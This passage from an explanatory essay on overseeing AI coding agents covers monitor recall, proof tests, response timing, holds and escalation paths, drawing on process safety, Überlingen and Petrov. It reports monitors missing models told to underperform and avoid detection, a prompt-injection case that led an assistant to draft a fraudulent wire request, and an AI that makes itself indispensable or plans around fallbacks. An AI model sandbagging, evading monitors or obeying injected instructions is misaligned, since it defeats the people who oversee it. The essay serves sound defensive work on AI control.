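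| Fixed patterns in *StepShield* | 86% | 78% | 8.6 | 78,000 |
| Guard model in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* | 38.8% | 1% | 3.9 | 1,000 |
| Statistical classifier in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* | 72% | About 5.4% | 7.2 | 5,400 |

The 5.4% follows from the classifier's other figures: it flagged 10% of sessions, half of them wrongly, and found 72% of the false claims.

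Even at base rates well above the example's, false alarms can far outnumber real ones. *HALLMARK* (2026) evaluated tools that look for invented references in research papers. If 2% of references were invented, only 4% of those GPT-5.1 flagged would actually be invented. *PreAct-Bench* tested predictive monitoring, which aims to spot misconduct before it happens. No model it evaluated met both of the limits it described as lenient: a miss rate of at most 25%, and a precision of at least 70% when 8% of cases are harmful.

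The precision a benchmark reports does not carry over to other base rates, but *HALLMARK* notes that its ranking of monitors does, so benchmarks remain useful for choosing between monitors.

A monitor with high overall recall can also be weak at detecting particular types of misbehavior. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) found that detection varied with the type of misaligned action a computer-using agent took. The differences were large in OpenAI's own tests. A monitor with access to both reasoning and actions caught every successful attack on a planted target. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on software tasks, the first stage of its production monitor flagged fewer than half of the cases, and far fewer when the instructions also asked the model to avoid detection. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, the same stage caught almost no deliberate underperformance.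 A company that wants to count a monitor as a barrier against deletions therefore needs to know its recall for deletions specifically.

### Why recall is hard to know

In the example, we know that 10 sessions a day contain a deletion command. A real company would know only about the nine that its engineers had confirmed, and would find out about the tenth when customer records disappeared. If the harm were harder to notice, such as an agent copying customer data to the wrong place, the company might never discover the tenth case. It would then see nine harmful sessions and nine alerts, and conclude that its monitor had caught everything.

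An engineer could look for harmful sessions that the monitor missed by reading the ones it did not flag. But only one of the roughly 99,000 unflagged sessions a day is harmful, so reading 1,000 of them at random would give the engineer about a 1% chance of finding it.

There may be no real cases of the worst kinds of misconduct. OpenAI's monitor has a top severity level for misconduct that is part of a broader misaligned plan. According to the system card, the monitor has assigned this level only by mistake or in artificial tests. That is somewhat reassuring about the models, but it means nobody can calculate the monitor's recall for such plans from real cases.

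Comparing a monitor's flags with people's does not reliably show what the monitor misses. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flags every transcript that employees independently flag, but GovAI objects that this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

Developers test a monitor by planting cases for which they know the right answer. The 89% that Anthropic reports for its Claude Code classifier comes from such a test. The precision of the result depends on the number of cases. If a developer planted 100 deletion commands and the monitor flagged 90, its true recall for commands like these would probably lie between 83% and 94%. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than 1 in 100, the developer would need about 300 planted commands without a miss.

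The main limitation is that the result applies only to commands like the planted ones. Engineers plant the deletions they can think of, and they may make them so obvious that any monitor would notice. A real one may come two hours into a session, after the agent has given several sensible reasons for working in what it mistakenly believes is the test copy. The company can reduce this gap by basing its cases on real incidents and placing them inside real sessions, but it cannot plant a failure that nobody has imagined. It therefore learns more from a miss, which proves that the monitor has a weakness, than from a catch, which may only mean that the case was easy.

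The test also has to cover everything between the monitor and the person who receives its alerts. Many systems use later filters to remove false positives, and these can discard real cases too, so the relevant figure for a barrier is how often test attacks reach a human reviewer. GovAI notes that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag artificial attack transcripts, but not how often those transcripts reach a reviewer.

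### Is the monitor running?

A recall of 90% applies only while the monitor is running. A monitor can stop working without anyone noticing, because a lack of alerts could also mean a quiet day. In the example, the company would at least notice that its usual 1,000 false alerts had stopped. But a more precise monitor that normally raised one alert a week could be off for a month before anyone became suspicious.

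The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a similar case at Anthropic, where a setting meant only for internal use disabled the filters for contractors. Roughly 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. The setting also disabled logging, so flagged exchanges left no record and reached no reviewer. Finding them later required going back to the raw transcripts.

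Engineers look for silent failures with proof tests, which are planned checks of whether a barrier would work if needed. For the coding agent, an engineer could send a harmless test command along the same route as the agent's real commands and check that the alert reaches the person on duty. A status message saying that the monitor's software is running would not reveal that the software had stopped receiving commands, though it would be easier to arrange.

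The frequency of the test determines how long a failure can last. Suppose the monitor fails silently once a year and the company tests it every week. The failure is equally likely to happen at any point between two tests, so on average it lasts half a week before the next test reveals it. The share of time for which the monitor is down is:

failure rate × test interval ÷ 2 = 1 per year × 1/52 of a year ÷ 2 ≈ 1%

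With monthly tests the figure would be about 4%, and with daily tests about 0.14%. The formula assumes that the test finds every failure, that the company repairs the monitor immediately, and that failures are rare compared with tests.

At 10 deletion commands a day, half a week of downtime each year lets about 35 commands past. The monitor misses around 360 a year while it is working normally, so this company would gain more from better recall than from daily proof tests. If the monitor caught 99.9% of commands, daily proof tests would help more.

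For the weekly proof test, engineers should plant a command that the monitor has always flagged, so that a missing alert means a fault. Such an easy command would still trigger an alert if the monitor's recall had fallen from 90% to 60%, so detecting that drop requires a larger and more varied set of commands.

The test must also cover every route commands can take. At Anthropic, the setting affected one group of accounts, so a planted test from an ordinary customer's account would presumably have passed every week.

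### When to test again

A monitor's recall can fall overnight when somebody alters the system, so a fixed schedule is a poor guide to when to retest. A new model behind the agent is the clearest reason to repeat the full set of planted cases. A monitor that did well on GPT-5.6 Sol by reading its chain of thought would have less to read from Astra. Monitors that examine a model's internal computations depend even more on the model, and OpenAI trains and adjusts them separately for each model. The company should also retest when it replaces the model inside the monitor, even if the new one is generally more capable.

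A new tool can introduce harmful actions that the monitor has never had to detect. For example, if the company lets its agent manage backups, the agent could delete the copies needed to recover a lost database, and the old planted cases would not include this. A new interface or account type may bypass the monitor entirely, so the company should check that the monitor covers it and run a proof test before anyone uses it.

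Changing a monitor's alert threshold changes both its recall and its false-positive rate. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* recommends setting the threshold from harmless traffic alone, which fixes the false-positive rate however rare misuse is. If an engineer raises the threshold to reduce reviewers' workload and false alerts halve, the company will see this the same day because it has plenty of harmless traffic. But unless it reruns the planted cases, it may not learn that recall has also dropped, say from 90% to 70%, until the monitor misses a harmful action such as the deletion of a table.

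Retesting after known changes will not catch gradual ones, such as a shift in the tasks employees give the agent, so the company still needs to repeat the full test set at regular intervals. It should also add every deletion command the monitor misses to that set, along with a few variations, because real examples are rare.

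## How quickly must a decision and an action follow an alert?

Even a highly reliable monitor cannot protect the customer records if its alert arrives after they are gone. To prevent harm, the company has to complete its whole response, from detecting the first sign of trouble to putting a stop into effect, before the threat causes damage.

### The timing condition

Written as a sum, the condition is:

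detection + queueing + decision + action + time to take effect < available time

The available time runs from the first detectable sign of the threat to the last moment when someone can still prevent the harm. For the coding agent, the first sign is often the dangerous command itself. Detection ends when the monitor raises an alert, which may then wait in a queue until an engineer opens it. The engineer then decides what to do and acts, for instance by revoking the agent's access to the database.

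The last term is easy to overlook, because an engineer who has pressed the button may assume that the agent has stopped. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways in which a correct order can fail. A server that has stored the agent's old credentials may continue to give it access after the engineer has withdrawn it. Programs that the agent started may keep running after the agent has ended. These failures are hypothetical and come from an analysis of a generic AI developer, which the researchers reconstructed from public documents. They used a language model to help generate about 250 scenarios.

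Their scenarios also include delays before anyone gives the order. An alert may sit in a queue, or someone may recognise the danger but have to wait for the company's procedures, for example because it is unclear who may order a stop. Shortening one delay does little when another is much longer. If alerts wait an hour for a reader, cutting the monitor's delay from 20 seconds to 10 makes no practical difference.

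### How process plants set the times

Chemical plants use the same calculation to decide whether they can rely on an operator's response to an alarm. Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, adds up the times for detection, decision and response. If the total exceeds the maximum allowable response time, the operator's response doesn't count as a protection layer. The calculation has no separate term for queueing. Leaving it out is reasonable for a control room where someone is always on watch, but not for an alert in a software team's inbox.

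Engineers calculate the allowable time from the process, such as how fast a tank fills, without regard to how fast they hope the operator will be. For detection, they assume the worst case. If an operator would notice the problem only on a round of the plant every four hours, Bridges counts at least four hours. INERIS treats a night watchman's rounds every two hours in the same way, and adds the time to walk to the control station, set off the alarm and get the fire equipment fully working. If the person needs protective clothing, the time to put it on also counts.

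Decision time is harder to estimate. Bridges says that operators normally decide within a minute, but he still allows ten minutes, or five for a simple process where the alarm needs little diagnosis. He bases this on older data from nuclear control rooms, which suggest that workers have a 90% chance of diagnosing a fault correctly in 10 minutes and a 99% chance in 40. He gives no credit for a response that requires someone to diagnose a novel fault. This could be a problem for AI companies, because an engineer who opens an unfamiliar session and has to work out what the agent is trying to do may well be facing a novel fault.

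At least two senior operators and a process engineer estimate how long the response steps take, and drills then test the estimate. At three chemical sites, in Malaysia, Canada and the United States, supervisors handed a randomly chosen operator a card that described an alarm and gave the time allowed for dealing with it. The supervisor timed the operator, and a correct response that came too late counted as a failure. The drills took place on all shifts with little warning. Each took about 15 minutes, and every operator passed.

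These results probably overstate how well the operators would respond to a real alarm. The card replaced the alarm, so the drill did not test whether they would notice one, and nobody was in danger. Bridges suggests doubling the error rate seen in drills to allow for the stress of a real event. In his worked example, a plant has 20 operators and 130 alarm responses, or 2,600 combinations, and tests a random sample of 131. Eight failures would normally disqualify all the responses, but with the correction for stress, four do.

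The database company could run a similar drill by planting a harmless command that looks like a deletion, at an hour when the engineer on duty isn't expecting it. The clock should run until the test account can no longer reach the database, because stored credentials may keep working after the engineer clicks "revoke".

A response that takes nearly all the available time is a poor barrier. INERIS wants the response to be significantly faster than the accident, and Bridges usually allows people no more than half the available time. He also multiplies the expected error rate by 10 if operators have only about two-thirds of the time a task normally takes, and divides it by 10 if they have more than four times the normal time and more than 20 minutes. These multipliers should not be applied unchanged to software engineers, but hurried reviewers probably make more mistakes too.

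Some threats develop too quickly to rely on people to respond. *Early initiation of safety systems*, guidance from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, includes the principle that safety systems should start automatically for fast-acting faults, typically those that take less than 30 minutes, with no need for human intervention.

### One monitor, two threats

Suppose the company's monitor reports 30 minutes after a session ends. This delay is realistic, since Carlucci and colleagues assume about the same delay before human review at the generic developer they describe.

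In the first case, the agent issues a command that deletes the customer table, and the database completes the deletion in 40 seconds. The alert arrives at least 29 minutes too late, so it makes no difference how quickly the engineer reads it. The top event in the company's bow-tie is the start of the deletion, so preventing it would require action before the 40 seconds begin. Interrupting the deletion halfway would only limit the damage.

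In the second case, the agent merges harmful code into the company's shared codebase, and the company will deploy it to customers 8 hours later. The monitor reports after 30 minutes. Triage, including time in the queue, takes 2 hours, and an engineer then needs 10 minutes to revert the change.

| | Deletion of live records | Harmful code awaiting release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Available time | 40 seconds at most | 8 hours |
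| Detection | At least 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Queueing and decision | Too late to matter | 2 hours |
| Action and effect | Too late to matter | 10 minutes |
| Total | More than 30 minutes | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Can the response prevent the harm? | No | Yes |

The second response would also meet Bridges's stricter limit of half the available time, which is 4 hours. The monitor can therefore be part of a prevention barrier against the harmful code but not against the deletion, so the company has to decide separately for each threat whether the monitor counts.

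In the second case, the table measures time from the end of the session, but the harm starts with the merge. If the agent merges the code early in a long session and works for another six hours, the alert comes six and a half hours after the merge, and the whole response takes 8 hours 40 minutes. To avoid this delay, the company could have the monitor examine each merge as it happens.

The other assumption is that nothing uses the code before the release. In one scenario from Carlucci and colleagues, automated systems have already fetched a harmful change before the order to stop arrives. If another team's servers fetch the shared codebase every hour, there is at most an hour to protect them, and the response fails.

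Companies have some control over the available time. If this company releases code at 9 p.m. every day, a change merged at 1 p.m. waits 8 hours, but one merged at 8:30 p.m. waits only 30 minutes. Requiring agents' code to wait at least 8 hours between merge and release would guarantee the time that reviewers need, and would be much easier than making the reviewers 16 times faster.

In the deletion case, the late alert can also help with recovery. Suppose the company keeps only one backup and overwrites it every night. An engineer who learns of the deletion in the afternoon can stop that night's backup from replacing the last good copy. Stopping the backup is a mitigation measure with its own available time, which ends when the backup starts.

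### Holds and after-the-fact review

For the deletion, the company needs either a response that takes seconds or a hold, which makes the command wait for the reviewer.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use "control" for operational measures that act before or while a system runs and aim to prevent failures. They use "oversight" for setting policy or reviewing what has already happened, which mostly serves to detect failures, correct them or give people a reason to avoid them next time. A hold is control, while reading a session afterwards is oversight. They add that oversight can prevent a failure only if it leads to some form of control. In the release example, the review prevents harm because an engineer can still revert the code. Otherwise, the company would know what was about to reach its customers but couldn't stop it.

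Whether a check counts as oversight or control depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. An analyst can describe the inspector as overseeing the line from outside or as part of a larger system that controls its own output. The same ambiguity arises with the reviewer who examines the merged code before its release. The timing condition can be applied without resolving this ambiguity, because it depends only on whether the response ends before the harm becomes unavoidable.

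After-the-fact review works well if people can easily undo the harm. Manheim and Homewood note that banks sometimes discover a fraudulent payment in time to reverse it. In *The Missing Layer*, Kumar and Jha (2026) imagine a case in which the review comes too late. An attacker hides instructions in a news item. When a financial firm's AI assistant is asked to summarise the item, it drafts an email urging a client to wire money to the attacker, and a busy manager sends it. The firm's daily review detects the anomaly only after the funds have cleared.

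Holds delay agents' work, which after-the-fact review does not. The company's monitor raises 1,009 alerts a day, and about 1,000 of them are false. If each alert holds up a session for 10 minutes, the agents lose almost 170 hours a day, nearly all of it in harmless sessions. That is an average of 6 seconds per session across 100,000 sessions. The holds let an engineer stop nine deletions a day before they run, but a tenth still runs because the monitor misses it. With after-the-fact review, the company would have to restore its database after each of those nine deletions as well.

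The monitor may cause more delay than the reviewers, since it has to check every command before the command runs. If each check takes 2 seconds, a session with 50 commands takes 100 seconds longer. The company could reduce this delay by checking only commands to the live database before they run and reviewing the rest later.

Later review also lets the reviewer see the whole session, including what the agent did next. But extra time does not guarantee understanding. Manheim and Homewood argue that real-time oversight of code written by language models is not meaningful in complex systems, because even the people developing such a system often don't understand what a change will do. Two hours of triage are better than two minutes, but a reviewer could read harmful code for two hours and still approve it. A timely response is therefore necessary for prevention but not sufficient.

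### When no reviewer answers

Sooner or later an alert will arrive while the engineer is asleep, in a meeting or dealing with another alert. Kumar and Jha address this situation in describing escalation, the last of five layers that they think any system for overseeing AI agents needs. They say escalation requires someone who receives the alert and can intervene effectively, and a system that "fails safely while waiting for judgment".

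One example is an agent that books travel. Before it can make a payment above a certain amount, the user has to confirm within 60 seconds. If the user doesn't respond in that time, the system treats this as a refusal and the agent does not make the payment.

The same default suits the deletion command, but an unanswered request shouldn't wait forever. If the agent issues the command on Friday night and an engineer approves it on Monday morning, the database has changed in the meantime. It would be safer to refuse the command automatically after a few hours without an answer, so that the agent has to submit it again and the monitor has to recheck it.

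However, stopping an agent is not always safe. Carlucci and colleagues describe an operation with a destructive step followed by a constructive one. Suppose the agent reorganises the customer table by deleting the old version and then loading a new one. If the monitor flags the loading step and the system holds it, there is no customer table until somebody responds. A stopped agent may also leave parts of the database locked, which blocks other programs that need them.

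The company has to decide in advance what the safe state is for each kind of operation, because nobody is there to ask at the critical moment. For the table, it could place the hold before the first step, so that the agent either gets permission for the whole operation or never starts. Or it could require the agent to load and check the new version before deleting the old one. Many databases can also group several steps into a transaction, which either completes fully or leaves the data unchanged. A hold in the middle of a transaction loses no data, although it may keep the table locked.

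A safe state can also stop being safe when circumstances change. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car that responds to trouble by pulling over and awaiting instructions. This works if a passenger can notice the problem, but if the operator starts using the car for deliveries with nobody inside, it may sit at the roadside without anyone knowing. Similarly, a hold on the coding agent's commands might be designed for office hours, when a developer is watching the session and will soon ask why it has stopped. If the company starts running the agent overnight, the held command still does no harm, but urgent work may wait until morning unless the hold also alerts someone on duty.

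### When the agent is faster than its oversight

Carlucci and colleagues address timing with three constraints. SC-6a covers normal operation, SC-6b applies when oversight has fallen behind, and SC-6c applies once losses have occurred.

Under SC-6a, "detection and intervention latency must be shorter than the AI system's operational velocity" for every action that matters for safety. Latency is a time and velocity is a rate, so the comparison cannot be taken literally. The natural reading is that people must be able to detect and stop an action in less time than the agent needs to carry it out.

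On that reading, the constraint is stricter than prevention requires. The agent merges code in about a second and the review takes 2 hours 40 minutes, yet the harm never reaches a customer. The researchers' own definition of loss of control is more useful. It refers to the time within which people must act to prevent serious harm, which is the available time in the sum above.

Under SC-6b, if oversight is too slow, the system must detect this and either throttle the agent or buffer its output until oversight catches up. Throttling limits how fast the agent works. Buffering lets it work at full speed but keeps all its output from taking effect.

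Throttling helps most when the delay comes from a backlog. The company's 100,000 sessions a day average about 70 a minute. Suppose the monitor can examine 80 a minute, but 120 a minute finish during two busy hours. The queue grows by 40 a minute and reaches 4,800, when a newly finished session has to wait an hour to be examined. Limiting the agents to 80 sessions a minute would keep the queue from growing, and a lower limit would let the monitor clear it.

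To detect the gap, the company needs to know the age of the oldest session the monitor has not yet examined. It can use the available time to decide when to start throttling. In the release example, triage and the revert take 2 hours 10 minutes, so with 8 hours available, the alert must arrive within 5 hours 50 minutes of the merge. To finish in half that available time, the company would have to start throttling early enough for the alert to arrive within 1 hour 50 minutes.

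Throttling also limits harm that builds up gradually. If an agent wrongly deletes customer records one at a time, at 1,000 a minute, it will have deleted 30,000 by the time an alert arrives half an hour later. With a limit of 10 a minute, it will have deleted 300. But throttling doesn't help against a single command that wipes the whole table, because the database takes 40 seconds to execute it however long the agent paused beforehand. Only the other half of SC-6b, keeping the command from taking effect, helps against that threat.

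If oversight fails to keep up with the agent and losses result, SC-6c requires the company to halt the agent, audit everything it did while oversight was inadequate and repair the damage. Before the agent resumes work, the company must also change the system's design to prevent the gap from recurring. This would be expensive for a business that runs 100,000 sessions a day, and managers would be tempted to restore the table from backup and carry on. But the agent issues ten deletion commands a day, so without a design change the company would probably lose the table again within hours.

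## Should the response be prescribed or left to judgement?

A crane driver who hears an overload alarm has to stop the lift and then return the overweight load safely to the ground. McLeod and Randle reproduce a human performance standard for this alarm. CIEHF wrote the standard to show how an organisation can specify what a barrier requires of people. The driver detects the alarm, decides what to do and acts, while communicating with a supervisor or a banksman, who guides the crane from the ground.

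The driver has to notice and understand the alarm within 1 second and be able to stop the crane within 3 seconds, both counted from when the alarm starts. Stopping is a prescribed response, an action fixed in advance that the driver takes after a defined alert without further deliberation. The standard rules out any judgement about whether to stop: "There should be no doubt or ambiguity."

Once the crane has stopped, the driver makes sure everyone is in a safe place, plans how to lower the load, and lowers it. This part of the response is left to the driver's judgement because the best way to lower the load depends on where it is hanging and what is underneath it.

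Under the standard, the driver must also be able to tell whether the alarm is working before taking a load, and must not lift if the alarm is broken.

CIEHF's limits are illustrative, and McLeod and Randle report no trials in which drivers met them. The crane is also an easy case for prescription because a stopped crane is usually safe, pausing causes little disruption, and three seconds is too short for anyone to weigh up much.

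### Following rules and using expertise

According to McLeod, following a procedure and exercising expert judgement are different skills, and organisations often demand both from the same people without noticing the conflict. They hire experienced specialists and then expect them to just follow the procedure. After an accident, investigators commonly conclude that it would not have happened if people had followed procedures. This assumes that the right procedure existed, that it was accurate and within reach, and that the people involved recognised the situation it was written for.

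McLeod's examples of expertise are Neil Armstrong's final moments before landing on the Moon in 1969 and Chesley Sullenberger's landing of an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009. Both are famous because they ended well. To know whether experts should depart from procedures, we would also have to count the times they did so and made things worse. McLeod wants organisations to be clear about which kind of performance they are relying on, but he does not want to abolish procedures.

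INERIS doubts that anyone can follow a rule mechanically, because people interpret rules in the light of their experience and the circumstances, and nobody writing a procedure can foresee every situation. Its scoring method nevertheless favours rules that leave little to interpret. The method credits a barrier that relies on people with at most a 100-fold reduction in risk. This maximum falls to tenfold if they have to interpret general rules to choose an action, and the barrier gets no credit if the rule is so general or so specific that they have to adapt it almost every time. The instruction "stop the crane when the alarm sounds" would not lower a barrier's credit, but "respond appropriately to suspicious database activity" could reduce it to nothing.

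The instruction "stop if in doubt" depends on a feeling that may never arise. McLeod applies this to the crew who burst the pipeline launcher. Their organisation could reasonably have expected them to stop if they had any doubt, but they misread the gauge and were sure that no nitrogen was flowing. An agent that mistakes the live database for a test copy likewise has no doubt, so telling it to ask when unsure would not help. A prescribed response needs a trigger that somebody or something can observe, such as a command to delete a table.

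### Two instructions at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. When two aircraft get too close, their TCAS computers coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* reconstructs the last minute before the collision.

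| Seconds before collision | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The air traffic controller orders the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller is busy at another screen |
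| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Tupolev's copilot objected that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The commander replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the Tupolev kept descending. The designers of TCAS had expected crews to react immediately, without consulting the controller. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, quotes the German accident investigators as saying that the only procedure the system allows after such an instruction is to follow it.

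FAA reports that both crews were following the procedures they had learned, which suggests that the Tupolev crew was not simply using its judgement where it should have followed a rule. The Tupolev's operations manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one, while the Boeing operator's manual clearly required its crew to follow TCAS. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German investigation, lists the Tupolev's descent against the TCAS instruction as an immediate cause. It also lists, as a systemic cause, regulations and instructions on TCAS that were incomplete, not standardised and partly contradictory.

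The accident is therefore better evidence about conflicting rules than about the choice between rules and judgement. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and also died, because the system could only work if both crews obeyed it. Two parties who have to coordinate within half a minute need to agree in advance whose instruction takes priority.

Aviation experts already knew of the problem. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, was still in preparation when the aircraft collided. It describes five events in which poor responses to TCAS instructions reduced safety and two in which accurate responses greatly improved it. In the first event, a controller's instruction was the opposite of the TCAS one. These seven events and the collision make a good case for following TCAS, but they cannot show how often a crew that overrides an automatic instruction is right.

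The database company could face a similar conflict if the monitor holds a command while a manager is telling the engineer to finish a migration that night. The company should decide beforehand that the hold stands until the engineer has examined the command, whatever the manager wants.

### Petrov's judgement

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning false and reported a malfunction. He was right; the satellites had apparently detected sunlight reflected from high clouds.

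Petrov later said he judged the warning false because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The case supports leaving room for judgement when a person has evidence the detector does not use, particularly when the response would be irreversible.

Petrov's decision to dismiss the missile warning cannot prove that human judgement is reliable. An officer who dismissed every warning without thinking would also have been right that night, and Petrov said afterwards that he had not been certain. His story is famous because he turned out to be right. We also do not know what would have happened if he had passed the warning on as genuine, since he had no authority to launch missiles and his superiors might have doubted it too.

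The two cases are consistent because they differ in how much harm a response to a false alarm can do. A prescribed response makes sense for a pilot because an unnecessary climb is a minor disruption, while ignoring a necessary instruction to climb can destroy two aircraft. If a nuclear power retaliated against an attack that never happened, it could kill millions of people.

### When is a stop worth its cost?

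This comparison can be written as a rule. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *H* the cost of the harm, and *C* the cost of stopping. If the company ignores the alert, its expected loss is *p* × *H*. If it stops the agent and thereby prevents the harm, it loses *C*. It should therefore stop when:

*p* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* ÷ *H*

Suppose that losing the customer records would cost the database company 1,000,000. Holding one session costs 100, including the engineer's time, and halting all agents for an hour costs 500,000. About 0.9% of the monitor's alerts are real, so the expected loss from ignoring one is:

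0.009 × 1,000,000 = 9,000

The expected loss from a single alert is about 90 times the cost of a hold, so the company should hold the session on every alert, even though more than 99% of the alerts are false. All 1,009 holds cost about 101,000 a day and give the engineer the chance to stop nine deletions that would cost 9,000,000. But halting all agents costs more than 50 times the expected loss from a single alert, and would be justified only if the probability of harm exceeded 50%.

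Under this rule, the monitor is useful because it identifies which sessions are worth holding. A session picked at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a deletion command. Its expected loss is therefore 100, the same as the cost of a hold, so holding every session would gain the company nothing overall. The monitor picks out a small group of sessions where the expected loss is about 9,000. In the remaining sessions, the expected loss is about 10, too little to justify a hold.

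The figures need not be exact. A hold on every alert would be worthwhile as long as losing the records cost more than about 11,000. If the engineer mistakenly released half of the real deletions, the average benefit of a hold would still be around 4,500. It would be a more serious mistake for the company to count only its own losses. Customers whose records disappear also lose something, and leaving out their losses makes *H* too small, so a stop looks less worthwhile than it is.

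The formula compares stopping with doing nothing, but companies usually have several ways to respond. Once the hold has kept the flagged command from running, halting every other agent is useful only if other agents are likely to make the same mistake and the monitor might miss it in some cases.

### Hold first, then judge

Holding the session should be a prescribed response to an alert. When an alert arrives, the company knows little more than that the monitor has flagged a command. If it treats all alerts alike, each has a 0.9% chance of being real, which is enough to justify a hold. Asking an engineer to decide whether to hold the session would only cause delay and risk a mistake.

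The pause gives the engineer time to find out more. If the engineer sees that the command is going to a test copy, the probability of harm is close to zero and the engineer can release the command. If it is going to the live database and nobody requested a deletion, the probability might be 90%. Even a response that costs 100,000, such as withdrawing access from a group of agents with the same configuration, may then be worthwhile if those agents pose a similar danger. The right choice now depends on the details, so the company needs someone with expertise as well as the ability to follow a procedure.

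The crane driver follows the same sequence, stopping without deliberating and then working out how to lower the load. The sequence depends on the stop being safe and causing little disruption. If pausing the agent halfway through an operation would leave the company without a customer table, *C* is much higher than 100.

McLeod and Randle observe a related pattern in bow-tie diagrams. Barriers on the left tend to belong to the engineers and managers who design the system and its controls, while barriers on the right rely more on the skill and adaptability of front-line staff. Companies that trust their systems tend to invest in the left side, and companies that are proud of their ability to solve problems tend to invest in the right. Even with a prescribed hold, a company still needs people who can restore a database from backups when a deletion gets through.

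### Google DeepMind's three responses

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes three ways to respond when an AI monitor, which it calls a judge, flags another AI system's behaviour. Each response requires a different level of precision (the share of alerts that are real).

| Response | What happens | Precision required |
| --- | --- | --- |
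| Shutdown | The developer shuts down the system and falls back on a safer one | Extremely high |
| Auditing | A detailed investigation examines whether the system is seriously misaligned | High |
| Replacement | A different, ideally harmless action takes the place of the suspicious one | Not stated |

The paper gives no numerical thresholds. According to the paper, the bar for shutdown is so hard to meet that even extremely confident flags should usually lead to an audit instead, except in deployments where speed is critical.

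A quick check can tolerate far more false alarms than a slow one. In the calculation for the database company, an engineer examines every alert although only 0.9% are real, because the engineer only has to decide whether one command should run. The audit in the paper requires high precision because it has to establish whether the AI system is seriously misaligned, which could take a team days.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* does not list a hold as a separate response. A hold resembles a replacement in which the harmless action is to do nothing, followed by a short audit, and the paper recommends combining replacement with auditing. It also describes generating several versions of an action with the same model and running the least suspicious one. That may help when the model proposes something harmful only occasionally. It would work less well for an agent acting on the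 assumption that it is connected to the test copy, because every version might include the deletion. The paper adds that if all the versions look suspicious, there is more reason to audit.

Doing nothing is not always safe, as with the half-finished database operation. In the paper's example of a self-driving car heading for a wall, something still has to steer. A weaker but more trusted fallback system may be unable to take over from a more capable one. An AI system that intended to cause harm later could make itself so indispensable that nobody would dare to replace it. The researchers suggest regular drills in which the fallback takes over, but they warn that a powerful system might predict what the fallback would do and plan around it.

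They also recommend using several judges, each with its own type of response. The company could keep its current monitor for holds and add a slower, more precise one to decide when to investigate. The second monitor should not be able to cancel the first one's holds, because the second monitor's mistakes would then let deletions through.

### What must the escalation path fix in advance?

Before the mid-air collision at Überlingen, a controller in Karlsruhe, who handled neighbouring airspace, saw the danger on his screen. He tried to call the Zurich control centre three times in the last 48 seconds, but its main telephone system was down for maintenance and the backup was wrongly programmed. He could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but regulations required him to coordinate first with the responsible controller, whom he could not reach.

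In Zurich, a controller was working alone at two screens. According to the BFU, management had for years tolerated one controller resting during quiet nights while the other worked. Karlsruhe had detected the danger, but the person who received the warning there could not act on it, and nobody was available to take over from the Zurich controller, who could.

INERIS gives no credit to a barrier that involves several people unless they know their roles and responsibilities, the messages between them are unambiguous and their means of communication work. The database company therefore has to decide at least six things before the first alert arrives.

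| What to fix | The company's decision |
| --- | --- |
| Trigger | The monitor flags a command to the live database |
| Recipient | The engineer on duty, whom the system calls by phone |
| Deputy | A second engineer, whom the system calls if the first has not answered within 10 minutes |
| Deadline | The system refuses the command if nobody has decided within 2 hours |
| Authority to stop | Either engineer can refuse the command, end the session or withdraw the agent's access without asking anyone |
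| Authority to restart | The manager responsible for the database decides, after an engineer has identified the cause |

The phone call matters because people who share an inbox may each assume that someone else is reading the message. The deputy should be reachable through a different phone provider, or one outage could cut off both engineers.

The company should give more people the authority to stop an agent than to restart it, because an unjustified restart can destroy the customer records, while an unnecessary stop costs a few hundred. The person who approves a restart should also not be the one whose project is waiting for the agent. McLeod and Randle recommend removing any personal or commercial incentive to give a barrier low priority. An engineer whose bonus depends on keeping the agents running may not use their authority to stop them.

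The same difference in consequences suggests that the company could let the engineers stop the agent even when no alert has been raised, but forbid them to release a held command without examining it. The engineers could then use their expertise to add protection beyond the prescribed minimum, but not to reduce it. This would not have solved the problem at Überlingen, where both climbing and descending could be fatal, so the crews had no safe default when in doubt.

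Drills can show whether these arrangements work. *Taking control* (2023), a proposal for an international body to oversee advanced AI, recommends regular tests of how long it takes to stop training a model or withdraw access to one already in use. The company could run a drill at night and tell the first engineer on call not to answer. It should also practise restarting, because people may hesitate to stop a system if they are unsure how to get it running again.

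### Fixed triggers and harm that accumulates

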